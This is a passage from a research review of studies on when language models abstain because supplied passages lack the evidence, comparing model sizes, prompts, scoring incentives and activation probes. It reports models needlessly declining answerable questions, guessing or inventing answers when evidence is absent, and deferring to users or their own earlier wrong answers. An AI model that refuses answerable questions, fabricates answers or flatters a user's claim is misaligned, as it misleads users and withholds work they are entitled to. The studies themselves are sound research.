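| Claude Opus 4 | 11.0% | 33.0% | 35.4% | 42.4% |
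| GPT-4.1 | 15.0% | 25.5% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| o4-mini | 21.5% | 17.8% | 47.9% | 32.9% |

With ten passages, GPT-4o declined almost everything, so the first and third columns alone give too favourable a picture of it. For the nine models, the discrimination measure d′ works out at 1.4 to 1.7 with a single text and 0.3 to 0.7 with ten passages, which means they were much worse at telling when they should answer. The needless abstention rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because even the answerable questions or texts in these tests were slightly damaged.

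Missing information is the kind of damage closest to absent evidence. On average, the nine models answered 11.5% of these questions when given a single text and 57% when given ten passages. An expert who checked a sample of the ten-passage questions accepted 87% of those with missing information, so faulty questions are unlikely to explain most of the increase. Extra passages on the same subject seem to make it harder for models to recognise that information is missing, as they did in the tests on patients' records.

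Muhamed and colleagues' main measure, refusal accuracy, is stricter than abstention because the model must both decline and name the right kind of damage. The best score was 73.0% with a single text (Claude Sonnet 4) and 47.4% with ten passages (DeepSeek-R1). Much of the shortfall comes from models naming the wrong reason. For example, when the single text had the wrong level of detail, models reported missing information 82% of the time, which a user would probably accept as a correct abstention.

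They also compared refusal accuracy across three series of older open models:

- In Llama 3.1, it roughly tripled from 8B to 70B, while accuracy on answerable questions fell slightly.
- In OLMo 2, it rose from 5.1% at 1B to 19.3% at 32B.
- In Qwen 1.5, it stayed below 17% from 0.5B to 72B, although accuracy on answerable questions jumped from 13.0% at 4B to 56.1% at 7B.

Refusing and answering therefore improve at different model sizes, as Muhamed and colleagues conclude. But they also claim in their abstract that "neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance", although performance did improve with scale in two of the three series. Their evidence on reasoning is a test of Claude Sonnet 4, whose refusal accuracy rose by less than a point when it could reason at greater length. Because refusal accuracy also depends on the reason a model gives, a larger model could score higher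 by identifying reasons better without abstaining more often.

### Checking claims with and without the evidence

In the newest of these tests, the larger model abstained more, whether or not it should have. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gave open models from 2026 a claim and at least eight short passages. The models had to judge whether the claim was supported, refuted or subject to conflicting evidence, or say that there was not enough information. Human annotators had given one of the first three verdicts on 255 of the 300 claims.

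In a second run, the researchers removed the passages collected for each claim and left only passages written for other claims on related subjects. A careful model should then rarely reach a verdict. The needless abstention rate in the table, calculated from the published counts, is the share of the 255 claims on which the model said it lacked information.

| Model | Verdicts with evidence (of 300) | Needless abstention (derived) | Verdicts without evidence (of 300) |
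|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 24% | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 44% | 21 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 40% | not run |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 69% | not run |

The 27B Qwen model was no better than the 9B model at telling claims it could have decided from claims with no evidence, with a d′ of about 1.6 against about 1.8. It looks twice as good at recognising absent evidence in the last column because it abstained more readily in general, including on far more of the claims that it could have decided. Its verdicts were right slightly more often, 81% of the time compared with 75%, but it got only 156 claims right overall, against 186 for the smaller model.

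One claim was that two named men had been sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The relevant passage described the attack and the sentence but did not name the men. The 9B model classified the claim as supported and described the missing names as a minor gap. The 27B model answered that it lacked information. The prompt required evidence for the whole claim, so the larger model followed it more literally, but the annotators had marked the claim as supported.

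Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt on the 9B model, which may have favoured that model. They ran compressed versions of all the models, with reasoning switched off. They contrast their result with *Sufficient Context*, which they describe as finding that large models answer and small ones abstain. But Gemma, the smallest model in that paper's main comparison, gave more wrong answers than the larger ones on most of the insufficient texts, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

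Without the evidence, 27 of the 9B model's 43 verdicts agreed with the annotators, as did 17 of the 27B model's 21. The models may have relied on memory here too, or the remaining passages may have had some bearing on the claims.

Another part of the study is closer to evidence extraction. A model played two roles that had to quote passages for or against each claim, and a third role, the auditor, judged the quotations without knowing which side they were meant to support. With the evidence present, the 9B model offered at least one finding backed by a quotation for all 300 claims, even though 45 of them had too little evidence for a verdict. The 27B model offered no such finding for 26 to 30 of the claims, depending on which model was the auditor.

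When the evidence was missing, the 9B auditor accepted only 12% of the 9B model's findings, but those were still enough to produce verdicts on 38 claims. Each verdict needs at least one accepted finding, so the model must have proposed at least about 300 findings, compared with 388 when the evidence was present. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, both roles quoted a passage about a prank website called React 365.

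When the same 9B model acted as a judge, it had reached a verdict on only 14% of the claims without evidence. Asking it to quote seems to have made it far less likely to return nothing, as happened with GPT-4.1-mini on the Wikipedia articles. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told one role to find counter-evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues did not have the 27B model look for quotations with the evidence removed, so their results don't show whether a larger model would return nothing more often.

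## Explanations for the effect of size, and what changes the behaviour

In the AspectSim test, models with 4 to 8 billion parameters abstained about 50 points more often than models with 1 to 3 billion, but models roughly ten times larger than those did hardly any better. At least five explanations for the gap are possible. Each leads to a different prediction, and more than one could be right.

| Explanation | Prediction |
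|---|---|
| Larger models are better at telling text on the right subject from text that makes the right point | The biggest gains come on near-miss text, without more missed evidence |
| Larger models have a stricter threshold for returning text | False positives fall but missed evidence rises |
| Larger models follow instructions and formats that permit an empty result | The gap shrinks when the prompt or software makes abstaining easy |
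| Larger models handle long text better | The gap widens as documents get longer |
| Larger models had training that rewarded admitting absence | Abstention follows the training, even among models of the same size |

### Comparing sizes within one series

Models from different series differ in their training data, later training and design, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models passages that were on the subject of a question but did not contain its answer. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 30B parameters, abstained in 0.6% of its responses, and Gemma 4, with 31B, in 57.8%. gpt-oss-120b, about four times as large as either, abstained in 31.9%. A test of only Nemotron and gpt-oss would suggest that size helps, while a test of only Gemma and gpt-oss would suggest the opposite. (The questions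 were not identical, because each model received ones that it had previously got wrong from memory.)

Comparing models within one series removes many of these differences. Rayeed and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on their questions about drugs and diseases. The table shows how often each model chose "Not enough information to tell" after reading a page. The d′ figures, calculated from these rates, measure how well each model distinguished pages that named the disease from the other two kinds.

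| Model | Abstained, disease named | Abstained, only broader family named | Abstained, neither named | d′, named and family-only pages | d′, named and silent pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 8.5% | 9.8% | 20.6% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.5% | 55.3% | 83.8% | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.2% | 58.6% | 85.6% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The 7B model was much better than the 0.5B model at telling whether a page contained the answer, but the 14B model was no better than the 7B model. The 14B model abstained slightly more on every kind of page, including those that named the disease, where its share of correct answers was 67.9%, compared with 71.7% for the 7B model. Someone who looked only at the pages without the answer might mistake this extra abstention for better recognition. The d′ values are approximate because the three kinds of page came with different questions.

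Size helped more in a test with mathematics problems. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models problems made unsolvable by a missing fact or another flaw, and told the models to reply "I don't know" to these. Qwen3 14B abstained on 54% of the flawed problems and Qwen3 8B on 47%. The larger model also solved more of the sound problems (67% against 61%), so it was not simply more cautious. On an easier set, the abstention rates differed by only two percentage points.

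Models in the same series can differ in more than size. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 14B abstained on 37% of the flawed problems, compared with 21% for the 7B version. But DeepSeek built the 7B version from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and the 14B version from a general one, so the difference could come from the starting models rather than from size.

### Better recognition or a stricter threshold

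The results for Qwen 2.5 don't fit the prediction that larger models gain most on near-miss text. Between 0.5B and 7B, d′ rose by 1.1 on silent pages but by only 0.7 on pages that named only the broader family. On the family-only pages, the 14B model was also no less confident in its wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 99%, compared with 98% for its right answers.

*LIT-RAGBench* provides better evidence for this explanation. Llama 3.3 70B was better than Llama 3.1 8B at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions about invented companies. The models come from different releases, though, so size may not be the only cause.

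Models abstain less when a text seems closer to answering the question. Rayeed and colleagues grouped the broad disease families by how many diseases each contained. Compared with a page that had no relevant information, a page naming a family of 20 or fewer diseases lowered abstention by about 17 to 18 points, averaged over the three 7–8B models. Naming a larger family lowered it by 6.5 points, which could be due to chance. A narrow category probably looks more like an answer.

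The threshold explanation fits several pairs of models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B. In the fact-checking test, Qwen 3.5 27B reached fewer verdicts than Qwen 3.5 9B both with and without evidence. But on contracts, Qwen3 14B returned text more readily than Qwen3 8B, so larger models don't consistently have stricter thresholds.

A stricter threshold also can't explain the large gain at the bottom of the size range. In the AspectSim test, the 1B models were worse both at finding evidence and at recognising its absence. In the Qwen 2.5 comparison, the rise in d′ from 0.5B to 7B likewise shows better recognition.

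### Instructions, formats and long documents

Small models may abstain less because they don't return an empty result unless the prompt makes that option obvious. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested this with three models of 11B, 20B and 30B parameters. They gave each model a question and a text, and in some prompts they included a hint that the question might be unanswerable, with instructions for how to reply if it was.

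Without the hint, the models' F1 at identifying unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, was 5.7, 13.8 and 21.8, from smallest to largest. With the hint, it was 85.6, 83.9 and 85.3. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the hint reversed the order, with the smallest model scoring 74.7 and the largest 54.1. Some of the apparent benefit of size disappeared once the prompt mentioned the option. However, the three models came from different series, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of size.

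Setiawan made abstaining easy by using software that forced every response to include a field containing either "answer" or "abstain". Even when the prompt gave no guidance on abstaining, Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer than 4% of the questions whose passages lacked the answer. The field may have hinted that abstaining was an option, although the prompt also included an instruction to use only the supplied text.

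Formatting errors don't fully explain the smallest models' failures. Rayeed and colleagues compared the probabilities Qwen 2.5 gave to the letters A to F instead of asking it to write a response, so a badly formatted reply was impossible. The 0.5B model still picked a disease for 79% of the questions whose pages contained no relevant evidence.

The explanation based on long text fares worst. The gap in abstention between the smallest and largest models in the AspectSim test should have widened with document length, but it mostly narrowed. Hossain and colleagues report abstention rates for the 70–72B models that exceed those for the 1–3B models by these amounts:

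| Kind of text, shortest first | Difference in abstention |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 62 points |
| Medical abstracts | 69 points |
| Peer reviews | 51 points |
| News reports | 49 points |
| Political articles | 33 points |

The difference between the 4–8B models and the 70–72B models was under four points for every kind of text, and slightly negative for political articles. When a long document contained a relevant sentence, smaller models had trouble finding it in the middle or towards the end, while larger models were more consistent. But finding a relevant sentence is a different skill from recognising that there is none. Length might matter more in contracts, which are much longer than these documents.

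### The incentive to guess

The remaining explanation concerns what training and tests reward. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argued that models guess partly because most tests give no credit for saying "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

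$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises a model's expected score however unlikely the guess is to be right. With a penalty of one point, guessing helps only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests penalise errors and state the required level of confidence in their instructions.

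For evidence extraction, the incentive also depends on how common absent cases are. Suppose a scorer gives one point for a correct passage or a correct empty result and nothing otherwise. Let q be the chance that the document contains a relevant passage, and a the chance that the model selects the right one if it does. Returning text then earns qa on average and returning nothing earns 1 − q, so returning text pays when

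$$q > \frac{1}{1+a}$$

A model that finds the right passage 90% of the time when one exists should return text only if the estimated probability that one exists is above 53%. If every training example contains evidence, that probability is always 1 and training never rewards abstaining. If almost no examples contain evidence, training favours abstaining, as it did for the contract models that learned to return nothing.

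There is some evidence that training matters. In *AbstentionBench*, size affected abstention in the Tülu 3 models but hardly at all in Meta's own versions of the same base models. However, the two models that abstained less after reasoning training had learned by imitating examples of step-by-step reasoning, so that result doesn't test whether a particular scoring rule was responsible.

Muhamed and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo 2 at four sizes, one trained only on example responses and the other trained further on pairs of responses in which one was preferred. At 7B, this preference training raised refusal accuracy, which requires the model to decline for the right reason, by 11.6 points. That is nearly as large as the 14-point difference between the preference-trained 1B and 32B models. But it also lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 4.0 points. Refusal accuracy rose by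 just 2.9 points at 13B and 0.9 at 32B. At 1B it fell by 4.0 points, according to the paper's chart, although Muhamed and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent at all sizes.

There are several objections to the incentive argument as an explanation for the effect of size:

- It predicts a difference between small and large models only if their training differed, or if the larger models learned more from the same training.
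- A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to be more cautious, but doesn't by itself teach it which documents lack evidence. A model that can't tell them apart could avoid the penalty only by abstaining more often on everything.
- A hint in the prompt raised the scores of Slobodkin and colleagues' models by tens of points without any further training. If those models had learned to guess, a short instruction could largely override the habit.

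Another objection to the proposed remedy is commercial. People may prefer a tool that answers to one that often declines, so developers may have little reason to change how they train models even if the published tests change.

### What hidden activations show

A model may have information about whether a text answers a question even when its response doesn't reflect it. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They collect activations for questions already labelled answerable or unanswerable, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the two. In its usual form, the probe calculates

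$$P(\text{unanswerable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x+b)}}$$

where x is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers that the probe learns from the examples.

Slobodkin and colleagues took the activations from each model's last layer as it produced the first token of its answer. They trained each probe on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions, then tested it on others. The unanswerable Natural Questions examples were hard because the researchers had paired each question with the most similar paragraph among the article's paragraphs that annotators had not marked as the answer.

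The table gives the range of the three models' F1 scores for identifying unanswerable questions. The last column gives the F1 score of a program that calls every question unanswerable, calculated from the number of questions of each kind.

| Questions | Model's response, no hint | Model's response, with hint | Probe, no hint | Always "unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37–46 | 85–92 | 83–90 | 67 |
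| Natural Questions | 6–22 | 84–86 | 86–87 | 82 |
| MuSiQue | 7–17 | 54–75 | 76–78 | 57 |

The probes did much better than the models' own responses without the hint. On MuSiQue, the 20B model had an F1 of only 6.8, which suggests that it tried to answer nearly every unanswerable question. Its probe scored 78.3, which requires identifying at least 64% of the unanswerable questions, so the probe must have identified many that the model went on to answer. The Natural Questions result is less impressive because always choosing "unanswerable" would have scored 82.

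A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To check for this, Slobodkin and colleagues altered the 20B model's activations so that no probe of this kind could separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The model's F1 on SQuAD 2.0 then fell from 50.1 to 31.2, so the information seems to influence its responses. Exact answers to answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the alteration did some other damage too.

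Liu and colleagues applied a similar method to newer models while they reasoned about mathematics problems. They trained probes on 2,000 pairs of sound and flawed problems, used another 200 pairs to choose the best layer of each model, and averaged the probe's predictions as the reasoning progressed. Accuracy rose steadily and exceeded 80% for most of the five models by the end. By then a model may have written that a fact was missing, so a late prediction could partly reflect that text. Slobodkin and colleagues' probes avoid this problem by using activations from the start of the answer.

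In another test, Liu and colleagues interrupted models that had failed to abstain and asked them to answer immediately. In over half the cases where a model had run out of space while still reasoning, it said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. When asked to explain why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. But the wording of the request revealed that something was wrong, so their explanations aren't good evidence that they had already noticed.

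The probes suggest that some false positives occur even when a model has detected that the answer is missing, because of how it turns that information into a response. This fits the explanations based on thresholds, instructions and training. However, the smallest models in these two studies had 11B and 7B parameters, so the studies don't show whether the 1B models that did so badly in the AspectSim test can also detect a missing answer. Both studies also tested answers rather than extracted passages.

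### The gains and costs of changing the behaviour

Changing one part of a system can show what was limiting it. For example, if telling a model that it may abstain greatly reduces false positives, the model was already at least partly able to recognise absent evidence. This inference holds only if most responses stay intact when the evidence is present. Otherwise, the model is just returning less.

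| Change | Source | Result without evidence | Result with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint that a question may be unanswerable (three models) | Slobodkin and colleagues | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 up from 37–46 to 85–92 | Word-overlap F1 down by an average of 8.3% across the three sets of questions |
| Accepting "unanswerable" if it appears among the three likeliest responses (20B model) | Slobodkin and colleagues | F1 on SQuAD 2.0 up from 50.1 to 65.4 | Exact answers unchanged at 87.1% |
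| Instruction to abstain if the page names only a broad category (three models) | Rayeed and colleagues | Abstention up 15.2 points on family-only pages and 14.0 on silent pages | Abstention up 9.1 points and correct answers down 6.3 |
| Warning added when a probe detects a flaw (distilled Qwen 7B) | Liu and colleagues | Abstention up from 21.1% to 73.9% | Correct answers down from 69.7% to 67.3% |

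Of the changes to the prompt, the hint had the best ratio of benefit to harm. The instruction about broad categories mostly shifted the threshold for abstaining. Averaged over the three models, d′ between pages that named the disease and pages that named only its family was about 0.7 with and without it. Its effect also varied widely by model. OLMo 2 7B's abstention rose from 45.0% to 85.6% on silent pages, but also from 7.5% to 27.4% on pages that named the disease. Granite 3.1 8B hardly changed.

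Asking the model separately whether the topic is present may also help, but Hossain and colleagues did not test their prompt without that question. Setiawan's required field is similar. A required field for the passage itself might have the opposite effect if that field can't be empty.

Worked examples can make a model better or worse at recognising unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, Slobodkin and colleagues' 30B model had an F1 of 43.9 at identifying these questions when the prompt contained no examples. With two answerable examples the score fell to 10.0, presumably because the examples implied that there was always an answer. It rose to 79.3 when the prompt included the hint and one of the two examples was unanswerable. The other two models improved even with only answerable examples, so the effect depends on the model. The drop seen in the 30B model could still explain why GPT-4.1-mini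 so rarely returned nothing when highlighting Wikipedia articles.

A user can also discard responses in which the model has low confidence, but this works only if confidence is higher for correct responses. Rayeed and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% means confidence is useless. For Qwen 2.5 14B, this was 77% on pages that named the disease but only 59% on pages that named the broader family. A cutoff strict enough to remove most of its wrong answers on family-only pages would therefore remove many correct ones too.

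Slobodkin and colleagues accepted "unanswerable" if it was among the model's most likely responses, which is another way to make a threshold stricter. This improved detection of unanswerable questions without reducing exact answers, which suggests that abstaining was often almost as likely as the model's top response. The result in the table comes from one model on one set of questions.

Liu and colleagues' probe-triggered warning looks most effective when judged by abstention alone, because many of the original failures were responses that ran out of space before reaching an answer. For the distilled Qwen 7B, unfinished responses fell from 53.9% to 11.3%, while made-up answers fell only from 25.0% to 14.8%. The warning therefore reduced false positives by about 10 points, although abstention rose by about 53.

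The wording of the warning mattered. The method also cut the reasoning short, and when Liu and colleagues did this without the warning, abstention increased, but made-up answers also rose from 25.0% to 35.2% because some unfinished responses became guesses. The activations still seemed to provide useful information, because abstention rose only to 41.6% when the warning was triggered by the model writing "I don't know" at an intermediate point instead of by the probe.

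Researchers can also train models on documents that contain no relevant evidence. The survey by Wen and colleagues describes training a model to reply "unanswerable" when it receives an empty or randomly chosen document. Many such examples are easy to produce, but random documents are unlikely to teach a model to reject text that is related to the question but doesn't answer it.

According to the survey, several studies found that training on such data improved abstention. Others found that it made models decline too many answerable questions, or that the improvement didn't transfer well to new subjects and models. In some studies, training on preferred and rejected responses reduced these needless abstentions. The survey found no research on teaching abstention during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

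### Confident replies and insistent users

The earlier conversation can change how often a model abstains even when the passages stay the same. In a study reported in November 2026, Pagadala and colleagues inserted a wrong answer that the model itself had given from memory before the evidence. They presented this answer in different ways. In one version, the model appeared to have already said "The answer is…". In another, the user was certain of the answer and asked the model to confirm it.

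The table shows how abstention changed compared with a conversation that contained no earlier answer. The passages were on topic but did not contain the correct answer.

| Model | Confident earlier reply from the model | Insistent user |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Down 31.9 points | Down 1.5 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | Down 6.7 points | Up 41.3 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Not reported separately | Up 21.1 points |
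| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | Near zero throughout | Near zero throughout |

Gemma abstained in 383 cases when it saw no earlier answer. When a confident reply had already given a wrong answer, Gemma repeated that answer in 160 of those cases and still abstained in 190. The reply did much less harm when the passages contained the correct answer, lowering Gemma's accuracy by only about one point.

The effect of the insistent user is harder to interpret because Pagadala and colleagues changed both the speaker and the wording, and also added a request for confirmation. A response saying that the passages can't confirm the answer counts as an abstention, so the request alone may have caused part of the increase.

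The added caution also affected questions whose passages contained the correct answer. On these, the insistent user raised gpt-oss's abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3% and lowered its accuracy by 12.6 points. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points, but mainly because it agreed with the user more often.
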